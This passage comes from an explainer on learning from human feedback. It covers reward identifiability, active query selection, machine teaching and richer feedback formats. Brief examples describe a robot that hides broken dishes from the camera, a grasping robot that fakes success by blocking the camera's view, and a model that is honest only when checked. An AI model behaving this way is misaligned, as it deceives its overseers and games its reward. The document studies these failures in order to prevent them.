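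### Does training add new abilities?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given score. Any examples, prompts or adapters in the program count towards its length. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. Without such a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent.

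They also tried the same methods on networks with random weights. The best GSM8K score was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The feedback and training methods were the same, so the difference shows how much pretraining contributed.

Critics object that later training must teach more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that performance kept rising with more examples. It also found that 1,000 maths examples improved maths performance far more than the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA*. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information required depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes can be enough for most of the improvement, but the last few points may take megabytes or even gigabytes.

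Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. The trained models improved mostly by finishing within the length limit and making fewer mistakes. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model seemed to solve only after training. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and it takes only 6 bits to single out an answer that appears once in 64 attempts.

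The best evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which trained a model on puzzles that involve replacing groups of symbols with shorter ones. It limited the length of the model's answers, so the longer puzzles required shortcuts that combine several steps into one. The pretrained model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with only pass/fail scores, it solved puzzles from both groups within 16 attempts. A similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter language model also produced shortcuts, including one that the training problems never required.

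Both sets of results make sense if training builds new procedures out of familiar steps. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of taking each one. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If it is rewarded for each step separately on easier problems, it can find each one in about 100 attempts. Identifying the three steps requires about 20 bits of information either way, but finding them in stages takes about 300 attempts instead of a million.

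In the puzzle experiment, 60 per cent of the training problems were solvable without shortcuts, so the model could start by solving those. But when the pretraining data rarely contained several simplifying steps in a row, the model never learned to use shortcuts reliably.

### Two reward functions that fit every answer

Feedback that teaches by selecting among candidates can't separate two that predict the same answers. Which one the learner ends up with depends on its prior.

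Suppose the dishwasher robot is considering two reward functions:

$$R_1=d-10b,\qquad R_2=d-10v.$$

Here d is the number of dishes loaded, b is the number of broken dishes, and v is the number of broken dishes visible in the video. Every broken dish was visible in the videos the owner has compared, so b equals v. The two functions therefore give each of these loads the same score and each answer the same probability. If R₂ started out three times as probable as R₁, it will still be three times as probable after 900 such answers, or any larger number.

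The two functions differ once the robot can hide a broken glass behind a pot. A load of 20 dishes with one hidden breakage scores 10 under R₁ and 20 under R₂. An intact load of 18 dishes scores 18 under both. A robot that maximises R₂ will therefore choose the load with the broken glass. Asking the owner to compare videos of these two loads would make matters worse, because the owner can't see the breakage and would probably choose the fuller load.

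OpenAI encountered this problem in the same project as the backflip. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Once the researchers noticed the trick, they fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after infinite feedback. The results are a best case because they assume that the trainer behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts.

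Suppose the trainer compares complete runs according to the Bradley-Terry model. Infinitely many comparisons still leave two kinds of freedom. One is to add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from state s to state s'. Φ can be any function of the state that has the same value in every starting state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the rewards of a run are added up, each state's Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. Only the starting state's Φ remains, so every run's total changes by the same amount. This freedom is harmless, because the best behaviour stays the same.

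The other freedom is that steps no run can reach can have any reward. This is also harmless as long as those steps stay out of reach. Demonstrations by a perfect trainer leave more of the reward undetermined, because the trainer never visits many states that the learner could reach. The demonstrations show only that going to those states would have been no better than what the trainer did.

For most kinds of feedback, the learner can still find the best behaviour in the environment where it trained, but a new environment can be a serious problem. Suppose that in the training kitchen, a plate balanced on the edge of the rack falls half the time. One reward function gives 2 points if the plate stays and −2 if it falls, and another does the reverse. Balancing a plate is worth zero on average under both, so trainers with either reward function would demonstrate the same behaviour. In a kitchen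 with a steeper rack, where the plate always falls, balancing a plate is worth −2 under the first function and 2 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in the new environment, its expected reward under the learned function can be any number. The theorem covers demonstrations and other feedback that depends only on the average value of each action. Comparisons between recorded runs avoid this problem because the trainer can see whether the plate fell.

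### Rare cases and human values

Real datasets leave much more undetermined than infinite ones would. If a situation comes up in one conversation in 100,000, a dataset of 40,000 comparisons has a 67 per cent chance of not including it. As a system becomes more capable, it also encounters situations it couldn't reach during training. For example, a household robot's reward for mixing cleaning chemicals doesn't matter until the robot can open the cupboard where they are kept.

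People's values cover a vast number of such situations. A trainer who has compared thousands of ordinary chatbot responses may never have shown what the chatbot should do with access to someone's bank account. Mistakes with the account could matter far more than a clumsy sentence, but they barely affect the average error on the comparisons.

In 13 of the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA*, the response partly or fully refused a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The 13 refusals may fit the rules "refuse requests that sound harmful" and "refuse requests that would do harm" equally well.

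Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because both rules would pass. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Combining several reward models helps but still leaves blind spots, as we would expect if the models start from similar priors and so fill the same gaps in the same way.

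### Does pretraining already contain what people want?

These gaps matter less if the prior fills them well. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about what people value, expect and forgive. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that later training works because it selects from a "normative prior" created by pretraining.

*The persona selection model*, a theory from the AI company Anthropic, describes how this could work. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many different characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a few bits of feedback can select a whole set of traits. A model that plays a considerate character in ordinary conversations would probably also be careful with a bank account, even if none of the comparisons used to train it involved one.

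Opinions differ widely on how far to trust this. The blogger agarriga argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that AI systems are already largely coming to want what their developers intend. *Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might produce a system with human values, but puts the chance of success at only about 10 per cent.

Experiments show that pretraining affects these tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Extra text about well-behaved AI systems improved the models' scores on alignment tests, while ordinary text about AI lowered them.

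The optimistic view also needs a prior that strongly favours good characters, not just one that contains them. The same text describes people who are honest and people who are honest only when someone might check. Both would give the same responses in almost any comparison a trainer could judge, so feedback barely changes the odds between them. The risk of ending up with the second character after feedback is about 0.1 per cent if pretraining favours the honest one by 1,000 to 1, but 25 per cent if the odds are only 3 to 1.

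## Do better-chosen questions and examples get more from each answer?

Suppose a dishwasher owner puts short glasses in the top rack and tall ones in the bottom rack, and a robot must learn the height at which the owner switches. The robot has a catalogue of 1,023 glasses sorted by height, so the cut-off can lie in any of 1,024 positions, and finding it takes 10 bits of information.

If the owner labels glasses at random, the robot can't be certain of the cut-off until it has labels for the two glasses on either side of it. This takes about 1,500 labels on average, or about 680 if no glass comes up twice. If the robot picks the glasses, it can ask about the middle one, then keep asking about the middle of the half that remains, and finish after 10 labels. An owner who knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples: the tallest glass that goes in the top rack and the shortest one that goes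 in the bottom.

Labelling random glasses is wasteful because the robot can soon predict most of the labels. Once it has narrowed the cut-off to a tenth of the range, nine in ten random glasses fall outside that tenth, and their labels teach it nothing. Narrowing the cut-off to 1 per cent of the range takes about 200 random labels, but only 7 well-chosen ones.

The owner's two examples can give more than two bits in total because the owner knows the cut-off, and the choice of glasses carries the extra information. Say the cut-off lies between glasses 500 and 501. Learning that glass 500 goes in the top rack rules out about half the positions, which gives about 1 bit. Learning that glass 501 goes in the bottom rack then leaves one position out of 524, which gives another 9 bits. The limit of one bit per yes/no answer applies to the average information from a question chosen by someone who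 doesn't know the answer. Almost any other pair of neighbouring glasses would have gone in the same rack and revealed much less.

### Choosing the question with the highest expected yield

Most preferences can't be arranged along a single scale, so it takes more work to find the question that would split the possibilities in half. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program keep a probability for every reward function a person might have. The program then generated pairs of driving manoeuvres and showed the person the pair whose answer would, on average, rule out the largest share of the remaining possibilities. In a simulated driving task, this method found the right reward function faster than questions chosen without regard to what the program still had to learn.

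This rule, called volume removal, has a flaw. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. Volume removal favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and nobody can predict how a person will choose between two identical things. The method worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a different pair.

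Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the answer q and the trainer's reward function ω:

$$I(\omega;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid\omega)\big].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about how the trainer will answer. The second is the trainer's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the reward functions the learner considers possible. A good question is therefore one that the trainer can answer easily but whose answer the learner finds hard to predict.

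Their example is a robot that fetches plates at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If all preferred speeds are equally likely, "4.9 or 5.1?" and "2.5 or 7.5?" both split the possibilities exactly in half, so the first term is 1 bit for each question. Suppose a speed loses one point for each metre per second it differs from the owner's preferred speed, and the owner chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The scores for 4.9 and 5.1 never differ by more than 0.2 points, so the owner picks the better one at most 55 per cent of the time. The second term is 0.993, which leaves a yield of 0.007 bits. For 2.5 and 7.5, the second term averages 0.26, so the yield is 0.74 bits, about 100 times as much.

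Choosing questions well helps less as the robot learns. Once it has narrowed the preferred speed to a range of 1 metre per second, even the best pair of speeds yields only about 0.06 bits, because the owner can hardly tell which is better.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. They subtract a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer, from the information each question is expected to yield, and end the session when no question yields more than its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal for their method, because a question's expected yield doesn't grow as other answers come in. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the example stops before it has narrowed the speed to a range of 1 metre per second.

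Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the information-gain rule reduced wrong answers, especially in the early questions.

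### Where choosing questions made learning worse

Large neural networks have too many possible settings for a program to keep a probability for each. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons so far, and showed trainers the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most.

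Christiano and colleagues found that, in some tasks, asking about the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most led to worse performance than picking pairs at random. A program that knew the true score gave the answers in this test, so the questions can't have been too hard to answer. One possible explanation is that reward models with similar training make similar mistakes, so they can agree on a pair that all of them get wrong. Another is that they disagree most about strange clips that have little to do with playing well. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and say that, ideally, they would choose questions by the expected value of the information.

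The value of an answer depends on what the learner would do with it. Suppose a robot has no idea which of two racks the owner wants for a mug or for a crystal glass. Asking about either item yields one bit. If the wrong rack loses 1 point for the mug and 100 for the crystal glass, guessing will lose the robot 0.5 points on average on the mug and 50 on the glass, so it should ask about the glass. A question has no value if the robot would act the same way whatever the answer.

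Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a system that works this way while a robot is acting. At each step it calculates how much better the robot's next action would be, on average, given the trainer's choice between two actions. It asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In a highway simulation with five possible actions, it scored higher and asked fewer questions than either a system that asked at random moments or one that asked whenever its estimate of its best action's value was uncertain. The calculation requires the robot to have already learned how to drive for many different preferences, so the answers only have to select among them.

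### Directing the trainer's attention

Choosing questions by information gain avoids those that are hard for the trainer only if the model of the trainer is right. The usual model assumes that the trainer pays equal attention to every difference, so it rates a comparison as easy even when the answer depends on a barely visible plastic lid.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address a similar problem in demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to people. A learner that treats the demonstrations as reliable will infer that distance to people doesn't matter, and will then have to use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

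The program sorts the task features into three groups before it asks any questions. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about features the trainer handled consistently, and discards what they seemed to show about features the trainer neglected. It treats features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, as counting for almost nothing. It then chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about the neglected features, whose importance is still uncertain.

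In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, this program scored 13.0 per cent higher than standard information-gain questioning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest improvement for any combination was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Both methods chose questions by information gain, so the improvement came from a better prior.

The program can also direct the trainer's attention, for example by showing that its estimate of how to handle the distance to people is uncertain. Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected prior and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and the explanation helped more when the prior was also corrected. People found questions with explanations easier and less tiring, but they did not feel better able to express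 what the robot needed to learn and did not clearly prefer having the explanations.

A drawback of the explanations is that people who consider only the distance to a person reveal nothing about how they would trade that distance off against keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The study with people gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it didn't test what happens when the program misidentifies them.

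### Choosing many questions at once

All these methods update after every answer, but trainers usually label comparisons in batches. Picking the ten best questions individually can produce ten versions of the same question.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a remedy from the statistical design of experiments. They describe each comparison by a list x of the differences between its two trajectories, and choose the batch that makes

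$$\det\Big(V+\sum_{x} x\,x^{\top}\Big)$$

as large as possible. V is a table that summarises the comparisons already made, and the determinant grows fastest when new comparisons cover differences that the earlier ones left out. For example, suppose the trajectories can differ in speed and in distance from the stove, and V starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ten comparisons that each differ by one unit of speed give a determinant of 11. Five that differ in speed and five that differ in distance give 36.

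In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learner that chose its batches this way performed best of the three versions tested and needed far fewer comparisons. The task was simple, and a program supplied the preferences. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds, so the saving depends on the task.

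Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, changed how a language model generates the responses to compare. Normally the model writes each response separately. Qiu and colleagues had it write responses that branch like a tree, so that two responses can share an opening and differ only from some point on. They collected about 20,000 comparisons of each kind for each of three tasks. Models trained on the branching responses beat those trained on separate responses 65 per cent of the time on average (74 per cent for conversation, 63 per cent for school maths and 58 per cent for summarising dialogues).

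One reason may be that a shared opening leaves fewer differences that could explain the trainer's choice. Trainers who skip the shared part would also have about a fifth less to read, as the average length of text to judge falls from 301 to 237, although the summaries themselves were no shorter. If each comparison still yielded as much information, this would raise the information rate by about a quarter. In these results, GPT-4 rather than human trainers labelled the comparisons and judged the finished models.

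### Can language models learn from a tenth of the labels?

Small experiments with language models show modest gains. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) estimated a reward model's uncertainty from how far the weights in its last layer could change and still fit the comparisons. They used this estimate to choose which responses to compare. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent when pairs were chosen at random. After 3,500, it predicted 63.5 per cent correctly, compared with 54.9 per cent with random pairs.

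Much of the larger gap could be chance, because it comes from a single run in which random pairs gave a worse result than they had with fewer comparisons. The best setting in that run paired strong responses with each other and no longer favoured the most uncertain comparisons. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another AI model gave the answers in place of people.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on a wide range of requests, including writing, coding and maths. In the standard offline method, the original model writes all the responses, and the reward model and the policy are trained only after all the choices have been collected. Their method updates both after every 64 choices, so new comparisons always involve responses from the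 current policy. It matched the result of 200,000 offline choices with fewer than 20,000.

Their program also selects the responses to compare. For each request, the language model writes 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. Each of 100 small networks predicts the choice for every pair, and the program shows the pair on which their predictions vary most. This is essentially the rule that gave Christiano and colleagues disappointing results. One difference is that each small network includes a part with random weights that training never changes, which helps keep the networks from all making the same mistake.

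One request was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a trainer's choice shows only which wording they prefer. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from better questions. Updating the policy continuously did much better than the offline method even with randomly chosen pairs, though it needed a small correction to the training rule to keep performance from eventually collapsing. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from choosing comparisons at two to five times in earlier studies, which covered a narrower range of requests.

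The trainer in this study was again a program, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its answers included random errors generated by the Bradley-Terry model, but none caused by fatigue or by overlooking a subtle difference. The same reward model also judged the final results. People might answer the selected questions less reliably, which would make the saving smaller.

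### The ceiling of one bit still holds

Choosing comparisons well can bring the information from a two-way choice closer to one bit, but never above it. Gemma reached its level of performance with 20,000 choices, which convey at most 20,000 bits, so it needed no more than that from its trainer. The 200,000 offline choices therefore supplied, on average, at most 0.1 bits each of what it needed. The large saving is possible because so many of the offline choices had predictable answers or compared responses that an improving policy would soon stop giving.

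Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion offline ones. By the same calculation, each offline choice would supply at most 0.001 bits of the information the model needs. This is possible in principle, but the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices they tested.

Trainer errors lower the maximum further, to 0.36 bits per answer if two trainers agree 73 per cent of the time. A learner can get more than that only by finding pairs that people judge more reliably and whose answers it still can't predict.

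### When the trainer picks the examples

In machine teaching, the trainer knows what the learner should learn and looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach it. Most of this research concerns tasks such as classification. Earlier work on teaching reward functions mainly looked for the best demonstrations in a single environment.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the trainer choose the environments as well. No number of demonstrated or compared loads in a kitchen with only plastic dishes can show how much the owner minds breakages. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows trajectories to differ in ways that the first doesn't, feedback in the second could rule out some reward functions that even unlimited feedback in the first can't.

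Their method treats every piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. If the owner prefers load A to load B, any reward function that scores B higher is wrong. The method lists every constraint that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, until the whole list is covered. Finally, it picks individual demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback within those environments in the same way.

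The experiments used two kinds of small grid world, each with 50 layouts, 10 of them held out for testing. With the same number of examples, randomly taught learners performed clearly below the best possible level on the held-out layouts. Learners taught with chosen examples reached that level in one kind of world and came very close in the other. Random teaching used slightly more layouts on average, so the advantage came from which layouts and examples the method chose.

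The best format for feedback also depended on how the examples were chosen. In the second kind of world, the agent had to avoid lava. With random examples, stopping the agent mid-run taught it more than comparing two runs, because trainers stop a run just before the agent enters the lava, while two random runs rarely differ in whether they touch it. With well-chosen examples, both formats worked almost perfectly.

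The trainer in these experiments was a program that had the exact reward function and a full description of how every training environment worked, and it made no errors. People usually can't state their preferences that precisely, and they can't see what the learner still lacks. The learner can estimate where it is uncertain but doesn't have the answers. Merker and colleagues tested explanations that pass some of the learner's information to the trainer, but the program still chose the questions in those tests.

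Without such help, people may choose typical examples instead of borderline ones. Suppose the owner with the 1,023 glasses shows the robot a typical short glass and a typical tall one, numbers 256 and 768. This leaves 512 possible positions for the cut-off, so the two examples yield 1 bit instead of 10.

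## Do richer kinds of feedback carry more?

A choice between two attempts yields at most one bit, but other kinds of feedback allow more than two answers. Trainers can rank several attempts, push a robot's arm, name the behaviour they saw or write a comment. Each of these is a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed the options.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula. It requires a set C of options open to the trainer and a grounding ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. If the trainer's reward function is r, the probability that they choose option c is

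$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}},$$

where β measures how reliably the trainer picks the best option. With two attempts in the set and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. After each choice, the learner raises the probability of the reward functions that made the choice likely.

The formula also covers behaviour that people don't intend as teaching. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it finish its run, so switching it off amounts to a comparison between stopping there and finishing. If the person could also have nudged the robot's arm but chose the switch, that choice is informative too. So is a clean carpet, because if people could have crossed it to reach a door but always took the paved path, the robot should probably keep off it.

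A choice from a larger set of options can convey more, but the learner has to know what the options were. When an owner demonstrates a chore, the options are all the ways the owner could have done it, which the learner can only guess. If the owner puts a heavy pot in the bottom rack because they can't lift it into the top one, a learner that assumes they could will wrongly conclude that they prefer the pot at the bottom.

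Jeon and colleagues also let a learner choose which kind of feedback to request, based on the information expected from each. In their test environments, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. By then the learner can predict most of a demonstration, but it can still choose a comparison that targets what remains uncertain.

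### Is the richest answer the fastest?

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured the benefit of larger sets of possible answers and the extra time they take. Their learner had to tell positive words from negative ones. In the simplest format, the trainer labels one word. In the second, the trainer picks the most positive (or most negative) of four words and labels it, which allows 4 × 2 = 8 answers. In the third, the trainer ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end. The words have 24 possible orders and the mark has five possible positions, so there are 120 answers.

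The trainers were simulations that drew their opinion of each word from the spread of real people's ratings. The response times come from a separate experiment with people online. The table shows how much teaching the learner needed to classify 75 per cent of words correctly when it chose the words itself:

| Answer | Most bits | Seconds each | Interactions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
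| Select from four and label | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The number of interactions the learner needed fell almost in proportion to the maximum number of bits an answer can carry. It needed 2.8 times fewer selections than labels, and 6.9 times fewer rankings than labels. The paper gives about 4.3 bits for a ranking, but it counts 120 possible answers, which gives log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits.

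Rankings need the fewest interactions, but selecting from four words takes slightly less total time, because each extra word adds about 4.4 seconds to a ranking and only 0.6 seconds to a selection. The difference of four minutes is too small to settle which is better. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that rankings give more bits per second than selections at every size, and that rankings of ten words give the most. Under a different assumption about response times, selecting from two words was best. The choice between ranking and selecting therefore depends on details of the task and the screen, but either takes little more than half as long as labelling.

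Real trainers might narrow that advantage, because the simulated ones never tired or misread the instructions. Rankings may also be easier to get wrong than selections. Of the 101 people in the timing experiment, 83 passed every attention check for selections but only 63 did for rankings, even though the checks used obvious pairs such as "happy" and "sad".

### Corrections that give only a direction

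Trainers often know that a car should steer further left without knowing the exact angle. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, let them say just that. Their method, D-COACH, is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH despite the name. The trainer watches the learner drive and presses an arrow key when an action is wrong. The program then trains the policy on the label

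$$y=a+h\,e,$$

where a is the learner's action, h is 1 or −1 depending on the key, and e is a step of fixed size. If the trainer presses nothing, h is 0 and the program stores no label.

With three possible values of h, a correction carries at most 1.58 bits for each number in the action. The fixed step may leave some of this unused. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the learner is steering straight ahead, at 0, and the right value is 0.8. The learner needs eight corrections. If it kept halving the range, as the robot did with the glasses, five would be enough. But the car would lurch from one angle to another, and a single mistaken key press could rule out the correct angle.

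Ten people used D-COACH for 20-minute sessions on two simulated driving tasks in which the learner saw only camera images. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm made no noticeable progress on either task in 20 minutes. An experienced trainer also taught a small physical robot to drive along a road from scratch in six minutes.

Much of the speed comes from training part of the same network to compress and reconstruct the camera images while the policy learns from the corrections. This requires no answers from the trainer or anyone else. Without it, the network has to learn from the key presses both what matters in the picture and how to steer. In tests with a simulated trainer, removing this part cut the learner's score after 20 minutes by more than half on one task. On the other, the learner took about five times as long to get close to its final level.

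The trainer still has to watch constantly. But an earlier version of the method also required recorded demonstrations, and dropping them cut the trainer's time by about 45 per cent on one task and more than 80 per cent on the other.

A push on a robot's arm conveys a distance as well as a direction. Jeon and colleagues describe a way to interpret the push in which the program smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to pass through the point the person pushed the arm to. From that one push, the learner can then infer which reward functions would make someone prefer the whole new path to those that other pushes would have produced.

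### What does an edit convey?

A trainer can also improve the learner's attempt and hand it back. Jeon and colleagues show that the simplest way to use the improved version is as a comparison in which it beats the original. Used this way, the edit provides at most one bit, however much work went into it.

Suppose a user changes one word in a chatbot's 200-word reply. If every word were equally likely to need changing, the position alone would carry 7.6 bits, and the replacement would add more. A learner can use those bits only if it treats the edit as a choice among all the edits the user could have made. It then has to assume the user was content with the other 199 words, which is wrong if the user was in a hurry and fixed only the worst mistake.

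*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a third approach. The learner trains on examples that each contain a request, a comment on the first response, and the revised response. Because the comment stays in the input, the learner can learn which comments call for which changes.

Edits cost more of the trainer's time than choices do, and the trainer has to be able to produce something better.

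### Naming the kind of behaviour

Comparisons work poorly when a robot should learn several different behaviours. A person who prefers a clip of running to one of jumping hasn't shown whether they also want the robot to jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask the trainer to name what a clip shows or mark it as irrelevant.

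A network learns to predict these names. The program then assigns one kind of behaviour to each of the robot's skills and rewards the skill for movements that the network would give that name. Other rewards encourage variety, so that the robot doesn't learn sixteen copies of the same run.

Hussonnois and colleagues compared names with preferences in a simulation where a moving point had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 regions of a circular room. Skills learned from names covered the regions much more consistently. Skills learned from preferences missed many regions even when there were only four. The researchers also prove that the chance that a preference query is informative about a relevant kind of behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the number of kinds k grows, while the chance for a name stays the same.

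Most of the labels came from a program. In one test with four regions, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or three seconds per label. With "irrelevant" as a fifth option, each label could carry up to 2.3 bits. Their labels differed from the program's 30 per cent of the time. If all five options were equally common, and every difference was a human error, with errors spread evenly over the other options, each label would still carry 0.84 bits. That is 0.28 bits a second, slightly above the limit for comparing two short clips. However, the researchers knew the task well, and they judged each clip from a single picture of the path, which takes less time than judging a video.

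A label also carries little information if almost every clip gets the same one. For one of the simulated robots, as few as 2 per cent of randomly chosen clips showed a relevant behaviour, so a label carried about 0.2 bits. Choosing clips that the network predicted would be relevant raised the share above half. With four relevant kinds of behaviour, a label could then carry up to about 2 bits.

Unlike a comparison, a name doesn't show which of two clips the trainer would rather see. Both clips may be labelled "running" even if one shows a graceful run and the other a clumsy one.

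### Do written reasons help a reward model?

A written reason should carry more information than a bare choice, since it can identify which difference between two responses mattered. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* on 6,766 pairs of chatbot responses. Trainers marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They had also rated each response separately.

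The researchers used the same pairs to train several reward models based on a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some learned to write out a trainer's reason and then name the winner. Others learned only to name the winner, or to give each response a score. RewardBench, a standard test, measures how often a reward model picks the right response:

| What the model learned from | RewardBench score |
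|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.0 |
| Written reasons, then the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, in the same format | 90.0 |
| The choice, as a Bradley-Terry score | 91.5 |
| The choice and its strength, as a score | 92.7 |
| The same, after training on separate ratings | 93.7 |

(A further adjustment to the last model's weights raised it to 94.1.)

Recording how strongly trainers preferred a response helped, although it adds only two possible answers on each side. The program multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counted as three ordinary ones. Rating each response separately also helped, because ratings and preferences contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, trainers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

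Training on written reasons produced a worse model overall than training on the choice alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more effectively by working out for itself why one response is better than by imitating people's explanations. Imitation also means learning a lot of incidental wording. But on hard pairs from general conversation, which most resemble the training data, the model trained on reasons did slightly better (82.2 against 80.0). Its largest shortfall was on maths and code (84.9 against 90.9). The researchers caution that their dataset is small and that more structured reasons might work better.

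One alternative is to check whether a model's critique makes the same points as the trainer's, regardless of wording. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses another AI model to turn a person's comments into a checklist of three to seven points, then counts how many of those points a critique makes. If the checklist has four points and the critique makes six claims, three of which match, the score is 2 × 3/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Unmatched claims lower the score, so a critique can't raise it just by making more claims.

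*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the similarity between human and AI critiques as a training signal. The signal was right 85.71 per cent of the time, and its errors made training unstable and the reward model less accurate. Good human critiques were also difficult and expensive to collect.

### When comments beat scores

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found a clear advantage for comments in a different setting. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A stronger AI model acted as the expert, writing a long assessment of each text and scoring it out of 100.

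The expert assessed a sample of the learner's texts, and a reward model was trained on those assessments. The learner then practised using the reward model's scores. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed new texts and the reward model was trained again, because a learner eventually produces texts that the reward model overrates. The learner's scores then keep rising while the expert's assessments of its texts get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

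Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement the learner made when the expert scored every attempt. Qwen made the full improvement with a third as many expert assessments, and about 80 per cent of it with as few as a twentieth. Haiku made the full improvement with a tenth as many.

A reward model that learned only the expert's scores did much worse. It used as many assessments as the most heavily trained version, but over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round. By contrast, comments alone worked as well as comments and scores together, at least in the smaller of the Qwen experiments.

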